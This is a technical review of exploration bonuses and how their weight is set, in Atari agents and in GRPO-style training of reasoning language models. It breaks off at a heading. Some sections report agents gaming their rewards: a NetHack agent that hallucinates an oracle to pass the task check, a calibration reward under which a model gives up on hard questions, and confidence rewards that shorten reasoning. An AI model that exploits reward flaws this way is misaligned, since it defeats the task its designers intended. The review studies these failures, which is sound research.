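In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that beat the human score in all 57 games after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The agent kept NGU's bonus, the family of 32 policies and the bandit that chooses among them by task return.

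It replaced the fully separate networks with one mostly shared network that has a separate output for each reward. This takes less computation and lets both outputs use the same basic features. The agent also trains the sum of the two outputs on the combined return, so the extrinsic output is no longer strictly an estimate of task reward.

The other relevant change is that every policy learns from every game. Half of the training loss comes from the policy that played, and the other half is the average over all 32 policies. This tended to speed up learning, whereas sharing data had slightly harmed NGU. One likely reason is that the new agent divides each policy's errors by their typical size, so policies with large bonuses do not dominate training. Kapturowski and colleagues also changed how the agent learns from actions that a policy would not have chosen.

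Most of the speed-up probably doesn't come from the bonus. In tests on eight games, the agent's performance fell most when Kapturowski and colleagues removed a method that passes new information through the value function faster while limiting how far the value estimates can move.

### Training the task policy on another policy's data

Decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL) separates exploration from the task more cleanly. Schäfer and colleagues describe the method in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*. One policy trains on r_ext + β·r_int and chooses every action in the environment. A second policy trains only on the recorded states, actions and extrinsic rewards.

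The tests used two small tasks. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a grid of N rows and has to step right in every row to earn a reward of 1. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a thousand episodes with 10 rows, and about once in a billion with 30. Each step to the right also carries a small penalty, which discourages the agent from searching for the reward.

Hallway tests the opposite problem. The goal lies partway along a corridor, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. Each step spent moving right or staying carries a penalty of 0.01. If the goal is 10 squares away and the episode lasts 20 steps, the best return is about 1.8. An agent that continues past the goal to see the rest of the corridor gives up the second reward.

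Schäfer and colleagues found that ordinary agents depend strongly on the bonus's weight and decay, and that DeRL was less sensitive to both in the same tests. In some tasks DeRL also reached a higher final return, and several versions needed up to about 40% fewer steps.

DeRL should help most when the weight is too high. An explorer that keeps walking past the goal still records the reward, and the task policy can learn from those records to stay there. If the weight is too low, the explorer may never reach the goal, so neither policy has a reward to learn from. The weight therefore still matters, but DeRL makes it safer to set it too high.

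### The cost of learning from someone else's actions

A policy that does not act for itself can misjudge actions it has little data on. One version of DeRL corrects for this as EIPO does, by multiplying each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

ρ = π_task(a|s)/π_explore(a|s)

If the explorer takes an action 50% of the time and the task policy would take it 5% of the time, the update gets a weight of 0.1. If those figures are 1% and 90%, the weight is 90, and a single lucky result can distort the whole policy. Some researchers cap the weight, which makes training steadier but leaves part of the difference between the two policies uncorrected.

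Another version uses Q-learning, which needs no such ratio but has its own problem. The target for an action's value is

r_ext + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the explorer has often tried the first of two actions in s′, worth 1, and never the second, worth 0.2. If the network guesses 1.5 for the second, the maximum carries that 1.5 back to earlier states. An agent that acted on its own values would try the second action, be disappointed and correct the estimate. DeRL's task policy never gets that chance unless the explorer happens to try it.

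Schäfer and colleagues saw unstable results for the task policy in several tasks, and suspect that the growing difference between the two policies was the cause. Penalizing this difference brought the two policies' returns closer together and made DeRL even less sensitive to the bonus settings. However, a strong penalty would pull the task policy back towards exploring, which the separation was meant to avoid.

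NGU and Agent57 avoid much of this problem because each of their policies plays some of the games. This requires more play, since some of the games add little new experience.

### Taking turns within an episode

The policies can also take turns in a single game. Pîslar and colleagues trained R2D2 agents with two modes, one pursuing only the RND bonus and the other only the task reward. The agent never acts on a weighted sum of the two, so the designer chooses when to switch modes instead of choosing β.

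The simplest rule switches after a fixed number of steps or with a fixed probability. A more informed rule starts exploring when the value function has recently been wrong. It compares the value predicted k steps ago with what has happened since:

D = |V(s_{t−k}) − (discounted rewards since then) − γᵏ·V(s_t)|

If the agent predicted 5, has since collected 1 and now expects another 2, then D is 2. The agent starts exploring when D passes a threshold, which adjusts so that switches happen at a chosen average rate. A bandit can choose that rate and the length of each period of exploration, again based on task return.

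On seven Atari games, with three runs each, switching between modes within episodes gave better overall results than choosing one mode for a whole episode or training on the usual sum of the two rewards. Good scores usually required exploring for much less than half the time, but the amount of exploration alone did not predict the score. In *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*, Pîslar and colleagues compared agents that explored for 10% of their steps, in bursts of ten steps. The agents that explored when their predictions had failed scored clearly higher than those that explored at regular intervals.

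## How is the weight set when language models are trained to reason?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. This mark is the extrinsic reward. Many researchers add a novelty bonus here too, but its weight works differently because training compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem.

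### Learning from a group of answers

Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO needs no value function. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers then get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

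This procedure tends to make the answers more alike. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 70% of the time and by another 10% of the time. The first method appears seven times as often, so it gets seven times as many updates. The second is missing from 43% of groups of eight answers, and in those groups, raising the first method's probability lowers the second's.

Researchers track the loss of variety by comparing pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k answers solves, with mean@k, the average share of the k answers that are right. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) continued a GRPO run from step 120 to step 260. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average mean@k rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but pass@k fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. In a test of writing database queries, GRPO raised the accuracy of a model's single best guess from 69.0% to 74.7%, while pass@16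 fell from 94.6% to 82.9%.

Longer training doesn't always narrow the answers this much. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers that all got the same mark and samples more. A small model's pass@64 rose from 74.6% to 76.2% with four times as many training steps.

### Novelty, surprise and confidence

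The state of a language model is the whole text so far, which is almost always new, so plain visit counts don't help. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead measures novelty using the model's hidden states, which are its internal numerical summary of the text. Punjwani and Goldblum apply RND to hidden states. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a simpler bonus, equal to one minus the similarity between an answer and the most similar earlier answer to the same problem.

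*CDE* (2025) rewards surprise, meaning answers that the model itself considered unlikely. For an answer of T tokens, its bonus is

r_int = −(1/T)·Σ log p(token)

Other researchers reward the model's confidence, on the theory that confident answers are more often right. One of the confidence rewards tested in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the surprise formula without the minus sign, so giving it a positive weight is the same as giving surprise a negative weight. Confidence rewards speed up the narrowing that novelty and surprise bonuses work against.

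### Counting with coin flips

Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, estimates visit counts with a second copy of the language model. Each time this network processes a piece of text, the system draws 20 random numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. The numbers are unpredictable, so the network's best prediction for each is the average of the values drawn so far for that text. After n visits, the expected square of each average is 1/n, so the mean square of the 20 outputs estimates 1/n. Similar texts produce similar outputs, so text the network has never seen gets a count based on similar text it has seen.

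A count bonus in a game would pay 1/√n at every step. Zhang and colleagues argue that this overstates the uncertainty of a long answer. When a model writes a token, the next state is certain, namely the old text plus that token. Only the reward is uncertain, with a variance proportional to 1/n at each token. Variances of independent errors add, so they sum first and take the root afterwards:

√(Σ 1/n_i) instead of Σ 1/√n_i

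For 900 entirely new tokens, the first formula gives 30 and the second gives 900, so the second could lead a model to pad its answers. But the argument assumes that the errors are independent, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their text, so their errors may be correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, 900 would be correct.

MERCI also divides the sum by the length of the answer before taking the root, which removes most of the reward for length in any case. Before that, it filters the bonuses:

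1. It keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer (20% for database queries).
2. It keeps only runs of neighbouring tokens with high bonuses and drops isolated ones.
3. It removes bonuses for irrelevant material, such as repetition, rare characters, or Python code in a mathematics problem where the model cannot run it.

### Adding the bonus to the advantage

The system next standardises the filtered bonuses within the group and sets negative values to zero. With E for the result and A for the ordinary GRPO advantage, the new advantage is

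A_new = min(A + β·E, 1.5·A) if A is zero or positive

A_new = min(A + β·E, 0.5·A) if A is negative

In the group with two right answers out of eight, if β = 0.4 and an unusually novel answer has E = 2, the bonus raises the answer's advantage from 1.73 to 2.53 if it is right. It would raise a wrong answer's advantage from −0.58 to +0.22, but the cap holds it at −0.29. The bonus can therefore cancel at most half the penalty for a wrong answer, so the advantage stays negative. ADOPS similarly stops a bonus from making a bad action look good.

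The maximum weight β was 0.4 with GRPO and 0.2 with DAPO in mathematics, and 0.1 for database queries. The weight reaches its maximum after 10 training steps, then decays towards a tenth of that maximum at step 200. The GRPO runs in mathematics stopped at step 120, when the weight was still at 44% of its maximum. Both the advantages and the bonuses are standardised, so β does not depend on the units of the count. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the best value differs fourfold between tasks.

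They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on six benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. These are the averages with GRPO:

| Version | pass@k (%) | mean@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 65.2 | 40.5 |
| Full MERCI | 67.4 | 42.2 |
| Roots taken before summing | 66.2 | 41.9 |
| Without filters 1 and 2 | 65.6 | 41.2 |
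| Without filter 3 | 63.8 | 38.9 |
| Bonus added token by token | 63.2 | 39.3 |

(The paper prints 65.8 for pass@k with no bonus, but the six scores it lists average 65.2.)

The gain in pass@k is fragile because it comes entirely from solving four more AIME problems, three from 2025 and one from 2024. The gain in mean@k is more convincing because it appears on all six benchmarks. With DAPO, the bonus raised pass@k from 66.9% to 69.0% and mean@k from 42.2% to 44.9%. In the database test, it raised the accuracy of the single best guess from 60.7% to 63.0% on familiar types of database and from 74.7% to 78.0% on unfamiliar ones. The tables don't report the spread over repeated training runs.

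The order of summing and taking the root made little difference to mean@k, but the bonus helped only with filter 3. Without that filter, the model did worse than with no bonus. The filter requires someone to know in advance which kinds of novelty are useless, so MERCI's success does not show that a count bonus can be added to any task without such knowledge.

### Before or after standardisation

*CDE* adds its bonus to the reward, before the system standardises the group. MERCI, Hu and colleagues' method and *XRPO* (2025) change the advantage afterwards. The choice affects what β means. Take groups of four answers in which the first has a bonus of 0.6 and the others 0.2, with β = 0.5. In the mixed group, the first two answers are right and only they get a bonus. The entries are the advantages of the four answers:

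| Group | Bonus added before | Bonus added after, no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | 1.16, 0.83, −0.99, −0.99 | 1.3, 1.1, −1, −1 |
| All right | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| All wrong, bonus for every answer | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| All wrong, bonus for right answers only | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, adding the bonus before or after standardisation gives similar results at this weight. But when every answer has the same mark, a bonus added before standardisation is the only source of variation, so β cancels, as it does in PPO before the first reward. Even at β = 0.005, the first answer would get an advantage of 1.73, and the other three, if correct, would get a negative advantage just for being ordinary. Adding the bonus afterwards keeps its size proportional to β and leaves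 the task's part of the advantage unchanged.

Hu and colleagues prefer the second method for these reasons, but they support the choice with algebra rather than a training comparison. With the bonus added afterwards, and only for right answers, they tested four weights on a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Weight β | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
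| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

Standardising does not remove the need to choose a weight. At β = 5, the model did worse than with no bonus.

A designer who adds the bonus first can limit the damage in other ways. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) standardises novelty among the right answers only and caps its effect at 20% of the maximum reward. It gives no bonus in groups with fewer than two right answers.

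### When every answer is wrong

Most of these methods give no bonus when every answer in a group is wrong, which is the equivalent of a game agent that has not yet found any reward. MERCI's cap is a multiple of A, so it is zero whenever all the marks agree, including when every answer is right. Hu and colleagues give the bonus only to right answers, as do Punjwani and Goldblum.

When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the novelty bonus to every answer, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". In many games, novelty is often a sign of progress because reaching somewhere new requires some skill. But a language model can produce endless new strings of random words without getting any closer to a proof.

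Because of this restriction, the bonus can't directly help a model find its first right answer to a problem. It may help indirectly, if the variety the model keeps on easier problems is useful on harder ones. DAPO replaces groups with identical marks to avoid wasting updates on them, but this takes a lot of extra generation. In Hu and colleagues' run, DAPO generated about three batches for every one it used.

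Hu and colleagues try to use the failed answers instead. They cut these answers into partial solutions, pick the one the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and ask the model to continue from there. Lower uncertainty was only weakly linked to a better chance of success (a rank correlation of −0.23 in 600 partial solutions from 22 problems). On its own, continuing from these partial solutions raised pass@1 from 47.1% to 48.0% but lowered pass@16 from 66.4% to 65.2%. The novelty bonus alone reached 51.1% on pass@1 and 70.6% on pass@16, and the two methods together reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

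### Weights described as learned

A way to avoid choosing the weights would be to learn them. Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026), in *SuS* (short for Strategy-aware Surprise), say that their method does so. They add a bonus to the reward of right answers, before standardisation:

r = r_ext + 0.3·(w₁·D + w₂·S)

In the printed algorithm, D is the distance between numerical summaries of the problem and the answer, and S is the difference between the result and a predicted chance of success. The paper says that the weights w₁ and w₂ are learned during training, but the algorithm has no step that updates them. The paper lists their settings as 1.0 and 0.0, but the best values in its sensitivity test were about 1.0 and 0.5.

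On 200 school mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 12.1% with no bonus to 14.2% in the main run, and pass@5 rose from 37.1% to 46.8%. With D alone, pass@1 was 12.5%. But if w₂ was really zero in the main run, that run also used D alone, and the two pass@1 results should agree.

The second term, S, has another flaw. The predicted chance of success depends only on the problem, so S is the same for every right answer in a group. If that amount is k, right answers get a reward of 1 + k and wrong ones get 0, which standardise to exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. S on its own should therefore change nothing, yet the paper reports 13.1% for it. If the program follows the printed algorithm, differences of a percentage point are probably noise. The larger gain in pass@5 may be real, but it doesn't show whether learning the weights works.

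### A bonus that did not help

Punjwani and Goldblum tested a plain RND bonus on three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They added it to the reward of right answers at β = 0.5, and average accuracy fell slightly in all three:

| Model | DAPO (%) | DAPO with bonus (%) | Separate explorer, one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
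| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6 | 29.2 | 32.2 |

They also tried weights from 0.25 to 2, with three runs each, and the bonus lowered the average score. Training improved the model's mathematics but modestly lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. Unlike an Atari agent that starts from nothing, a language model already has knowledge that this training can damage. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a mathematics checker rewards only a narrow part of that knowledge, so it can neither detect nor repair damage to the rest.

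This result seems to contradict MERCI's. The two studies differ in their models, their bonuses and where they add them, and Punjwani and Goldblum use the RND error without rescaling or filtering it. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. In a smaller test, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a document-searching agent a bonus of 0.1 for finding a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. Training with the bonus widened the range of problems the agent could solve less than training on the task reward alone did, although a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

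The last column of the table shows Punjwani and Goldblum's alternative, which follows the logic of DeRL. One copy of the model trains with the bonus for 200 steps. They keep only its shortest right answer to each problem, up to 500 in all, and train a second copy to imitate them. The second copy then trains for 100 steps on the checker's marks alone. Several explorer weights gave better results than DAPO, and about 0.5 worked best. Selecting the answers also mattered. On AIME 2024, the full method scored 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for DAPO and 49.8% for the method with unselected answers.

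### Mixing confidence with checked answers

Developers may want a model to answer correctly and to state accurately how likely its answer is to be right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards for both at once. These rewards are at least partly extrinsic, because the system compares the stated confidence with the checker's mark. The paper found that badly designed rewards led to lower accuracy than training on accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions.

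A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how the weight can cause this. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let p be the stated confidence, and let the reward be

r = c − β·(p − c)²

If the model has a probability q of being right and states it honestly, it expects q − β·q·(1 − q). It can also give an answer it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, for a certain reward of 0. Giving up is better when

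q < 1 − 1/β

The model never gains by giving up on a question when β is 1 or less, but at β = 2 it earns more reward by giving up whenever its chance q of answering correctly is below 0.5. With q = 0.2, for example, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12. The model would then look well calibrated while solving fewer hard problems.

### Confidence without a checker

Some researchers leave out the checker and train on confidence alone, which is the limit of a very large β. Jin and colleagues tried four such rewards on programming problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At first they worked well. One reached an accuracy of 16.6% after 30 steps, while GRPO with checked answers reached 15.4% after 100. All four then stalled or declined, and the worst was down to 9.3% by step 200. The answers had changed as follows by step 100:

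| Measure | Early in training | Checked answers | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Uncertainty per token | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2–5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

The models became more confident without becoming better at programming. Part of the increase came from leaving out the reasoning, where a model is less certain because there are several ways to continue. Repetition also raises confidence, because repeated text is easy to predict.

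All four rewards average over the tokens, so they do not directly favour short answers. Some other rewards do, such as one listed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward of this type they tested, including rewards for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. They argue that such rewards only strengthen preferences the model already has. If 45% of its answers to a problem give one wrong result and 40% give the right one, a majority reward makes the wrong result more common. How soon training collapsed depended mainly on how often the model's initial confidence was justified, not on the details of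 the method. Training did not collapse on small sets of problems.

Training on confidence produces early gains, so Jin and colleagues tested whether it was a useful first stage before training on checked answers. They trained models on confidence for different lengths of time, then continued with GRPO, and found no significant improvement over using GRPO from the start.

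## What do agents trained on the mixture do that the task does not call for?

A task score shows how much extrinsic reward an agent collects, but not what it does the rest of the time. When an agent with a bonus does things that don't help with the task, there are three possible causes:

- The sum favours the behaviour. The agent has found real novelty and gains more from the bonus than it loses on the task. A lower weight should help.
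- Learning has not finished. The behaviour isn't the best one even for the sum, and more training should remove it.
- The bonus measures the wrong thing. The agent earns it for something that teaches it nothing useful, such as random noise or the randomly placed dots that kept RND agents in a corridor. A lower weight limits the damage, but the real remedy is a different bonus.

### Dancing with skulls

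Under the heading "dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues report that their RND agents often started to interact with dangerous objects in *Montezuma's Revenge* once they had collected all the extrinsic rewards they could reliably get. The agents jumped back and forth over a deadly moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. RND agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*.

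Burda and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience compared with safe ones. An agent that hovers around a skull often dies within moments, so the predictor network is trained on few screens of it surviving there, and its error on them stays high. This account fits one recorded episode, in which the bonus peaked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle.

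In this case the summed reward probably does favour the behaviour. An agent that expects no more extrinsic reward loses almost nothing on the task by dancing, so even a very small intrinsic weight is enough. It also loses little by dying, because the intrinsic return continues into the next game. Dancing need not lower the score, but it takes time the agent could spend looking for new rooms. However, the evidence comes from watching agents play. Burda and colleagues give no figures on how often the agents danced, or on whether agents without a bonus also linger near hazards once they run out of rewards.

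### Long rallies in Pong

The behaviour a bonus favours is easier to see when the agent receives no other reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments using only a bonus for errors in predicting the features of the next screen. The agents outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on which features were predicted. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting bricks creates new patterns and also earns points.

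In *Pong*, games got longer while scores levelled off, because the agents were keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win the point. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator broke, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agents' actions.

These agents generally avoided dying, since death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. This suggests that the agents that danced with skulls sought the near misses, not death.

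### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction errors works only if the errors shrink with experience, and errors on truly random events don't. Suppose a coin shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. At γ = 0.99, by the earlier threshold for endless loops, any weight above 0.04 will keep the agent flipping the coin instead of going to a goal worth 1. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after the usual example of a television showing static or random channels.

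The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues tested this literally, in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without a bonus, it never found the goal. With the bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both ICM's features and random features, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

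ICM's features should not represent a television that the agent can't influence, just as they don't represent leaves moving in the wind. But when the agent has the remote control, a change in the picture shows which action it took, so the features have to represent the picture.

The same study found no such effect in its ordinary games, but Burda and colleagues found one in the RND paper, where they also trained agents on a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Their version of *Montezuma's Revenge* sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the edge of a room can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room. The agents ended up going back and forth between two rooms and finished with a mean score of 400, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus.

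### What RND removes, and what it leaves

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

1. The model has trained on too few similar examples.
2. The thing it predicts is random.
3. The model lacks the information or the capacity to predict it.
4. Training fails to find the best prediction the model could make.

Only the first indicates novelty. RND's target is a fixed function of the screen that the predictor network can represent, which removes the second and third but leaves the fourth.

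Noise can still attract an RND agent by producing new screens. If a television has 30 channels, each showing one still image, the predictor soon learns all 30 and the bonus fades, even though the next channel is unpredictable. If the television shows static, every screen is new. The predictor may eventually learn to handle static in general, but until then the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching it.

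In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested RND in a four-room maze, with the usual coefficients of 2 for the extrinsic reward and 1 for the intrinsic reward. In one room, the agent's observation included a new random number at every step. The RND agents spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as agents trained with SGCRL, a method that has no separate bonus and leads agents towards states that resemble the goal. The difference persisted after the agents had found the goal.

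Some of this difference may not be due to the noise. The start and the goal were in opposite corners, so the route through the noisy room was about as short as the other one. A better comparison would be with PPO without a bonus, or with the same agents when the room had no noise. The noise also did limited harm to task performance, as the RND agents' success rate fell by about 11% from 90%.

A second test replaced the random number with an extra direction in which the agent could move freely but never needed to. RND agents visited 65% of the enlarged maze and SGCRL agents 40%. Because nothing in this test was random, the extra direction offered only novelty that was irrelevant to the task, and RND has no way to detect that irrelevance.

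### Bonuses that discount noise

Two groups have tried to fix the bonus itself. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a model to predict both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be. Their bonus, AMA, subtracts the expected noise σ̂² from the squared error:

r_int = (s′ − ŝ′)² − η·σ̂²

With η = 1, the bonus averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the model has learned the coin's odds. In small grid worlds with a television that the agent controlled, agents with this bonus explored widely, while agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus got stuck.

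Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward learning progress in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, much as Schmidhuber did in 1991. Their bonus, LPM, is the error expected from the previous version of the model minus the error of the current one, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the model has learned the coin's odds, the two errors are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero.

They compared several bonuses in Mountain Car, with five runs each. In the noisy version, the agent could trigger an action that froze the car and showed random numbers instead of its true position and speed. The table gives the average share of the possible combinations of position and speed that the agents visited:

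| Bonus | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

RND lost a smaller share of its coverage than ICM, which is consistent with the argument that RND removes part of the problem. But attraction to the noise doesn't account for all of the loss, because the car can't move while it is frozen. Even an agent that triggered the noise by accident would cover less ground. AMA also did badly, although it was designed for exactly this kind of noise.

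### Comparing agents with and without a bonus

These experiments all use environments built, or at least well suited, to expose a flaw. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues instead asked how much bonuses change behaviour in ordinary tasks. They chose MiniGrid tasks that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they could compare agents trained with and without one. The tasks were an 8×8 DoorKey, an empty room, FourRooms (find a goal in one of four rooms) and RedBlueDoors (open a red door and then a blue one). They also trained agents on a 16×16 DoorKey, but left it out of the behaviour comparison because most of the agents had not learned it by the end of training.

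They tested three bonuses: visit counts, ICM, and the entropy of the policy, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. They tested each with and without GRM, which subtracts every bonus again later in the episode, and trained ten agents per combination. They tuned the weights by hand for each task, and the weights ranged from 1 down to 0.000001.

To compare behaviour, they ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten random maps and counted the visits to every square. With S for an agent's visits to a square, S′ for those of the agent without a bonus, and N for the number of steps, the divergence is

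D = (1/N)·Σ|S − S′|

It is 0 if the two agents spend their time in the same places and 2 if they never visit the same square. Half of D is the share of steps that would have to move to other squares to make the two patterns match. The table gives the averages without GRM and with it:

| Bonus | DoorKey 8×8 | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
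| Entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

Without GRM, the divergence ranges from 0.27 to 0.99, so about 14% to 50% of the agents' steps were in different places. GRM reduced the divergence in five cases and increased it in seven. In two of those seven, visit counts in FourRooms and RedBlueDoors, the weight was also 10 to 20 times lower with GRM, so the increase can't be attributed to GRM alone.

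An agent with a high divergence can still behave well. In the empty room, the agents with the entropy bonus had a divergence of 0.77 and followed an almost perfect route, while the agents without a bonus took needless detours. In RedBlueDoors, however, the entropy agents went to the red door and then seemed to ignore the blue one.

The signs of distraction are clearest in FourRooms, where every bonus except entropy combined with GRM lowered the average return. Agents with ICM or entropy spent too long searching inside rooms, and agents with visit counts and GRM hardly went near the goal on the map that the researchers examined.

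### How much of the divergence is chance?

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report the divergence between two agents trained without a bonus. Such agents would also differ, because each run starts from different random numbers. In the empty room, one agent might walk along the top wall and down the right side, while another walks down the left side and along the bottom. Their divergence would be close to 2, although both would reach the goal in nearly the same number of steps.

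Failed runs add to this. Without a bonus, two of the ten agents never learned DoorKey, and two never learned RedBlueDoors. In each task, a random pair of agents therefore has a 36% chance of including one that succeeded and one that failed. If such pairs had a divergence of 1, they alone would bring the average to 0.36, more than ICM's value in DoorKey.

The highest value in the table is hard to attribute to the bonus. It comes from RedBlueDoors, where the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.000001. With six actions, the entropy is at most 1.8, so at γ = 0.99 the weighted bonuses could add up to at most 0.0002, while success earned close to 1. All the agents, including those without a bonus, also trained with PPO's usual entropy term, which was 500 times as strong. Such a small bonus could still have affected the early updates if the program standardised its advantages, but it could not have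 made the final behaviour worthwhile. Chance and unfinished learning are more likely explanations.

For visit counts in FourRooms, the summed reward may actually have favoured wandering. With the weight of 1 that was used, the earlier waiting formula implies that a state remains more attractive than a goal worth 0.9 one step away until the agent has visited that state about 12,000 times. The settings for each run (1,000 rounds of 128 steps in 16 parallel games) give about 2 million steps, enough for only about 170 states to be visited that often. FourRooms has many more states than that, because the agent's position, its direction and the goal's location all vary.

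The paper also gives the length of training as 10 million frames and as 20.48 million, which equals the total for ten runs of 2.048 million. If each run had only about 2 million steps, many agents were probably still learning. That would also help explain why GRM did not bring behaviour closer to the baseline, because its guarantee is about which policies are best, and both groups of agents may have stopped training before reaching one.

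The missing baseline would be easy to compute, because the ten agents without a bonus already form 45 pairs. Without it, the table can't show how much any of the bonuses changed the agents' behaviour.

### A loophole that neither reward exposed alone

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) describe a case that fits none of the three causes. They asked a language model which of two messages from the game NetHack described the better event, and trained an intrinsic reward on its answers. Agents trained only on this reward played sensibly, killing monsters and surviving longer than agents trained on the game score.

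In one NetHack task, the agent earned an extrinsic reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but some had learned to look for a hallucinogen instead. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, and a hallucinated oracle passed the task's check. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 26 surprising behaviours of AI systems.

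Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the intrinsic reward led to reasonable behaviour by itself, but the agent did not do the task once they added the task's reward. The flaw was in the extrinsic reward, and the intrinsic reward probably helped the agent survive long enough to find it. A lower weight on the intrinsic reward might have hidden the flaw by making the agent less likely to find it. Policy-invariant methods such as GRM would not have removed the flaw either, since they preserve whatever behaviour is best under the extrinsic reward, even when that reward is flawed.

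## Could an agent come to value the bonus for its own sake?

An agent that keeps jumping over a deadly skull may look as if it enjoys the danger, but we can't tell from the jumping alone what it is aiming at. Someone who says that such an agent "values" novelty could be making any of three claims:

1. The agent collects the bonus because the bonus is part of what it trains on.
2. The trained agent aims at novelty, meaning that it seeks out new things even in situations unlike those of its training.
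3. The agent keeps seeking novelty after its designers switch the bonus off.

The blog post *Goal Hijacking* formally compares only the returns of two policies. This comparison shows which policy the training objective favours, but not what the agent would do in a new environment. The post defines its subject as a case where the "instrumental reward becomes the terminal goal", which sounds like a further claim about the agent's aims.

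### What would count as evidence

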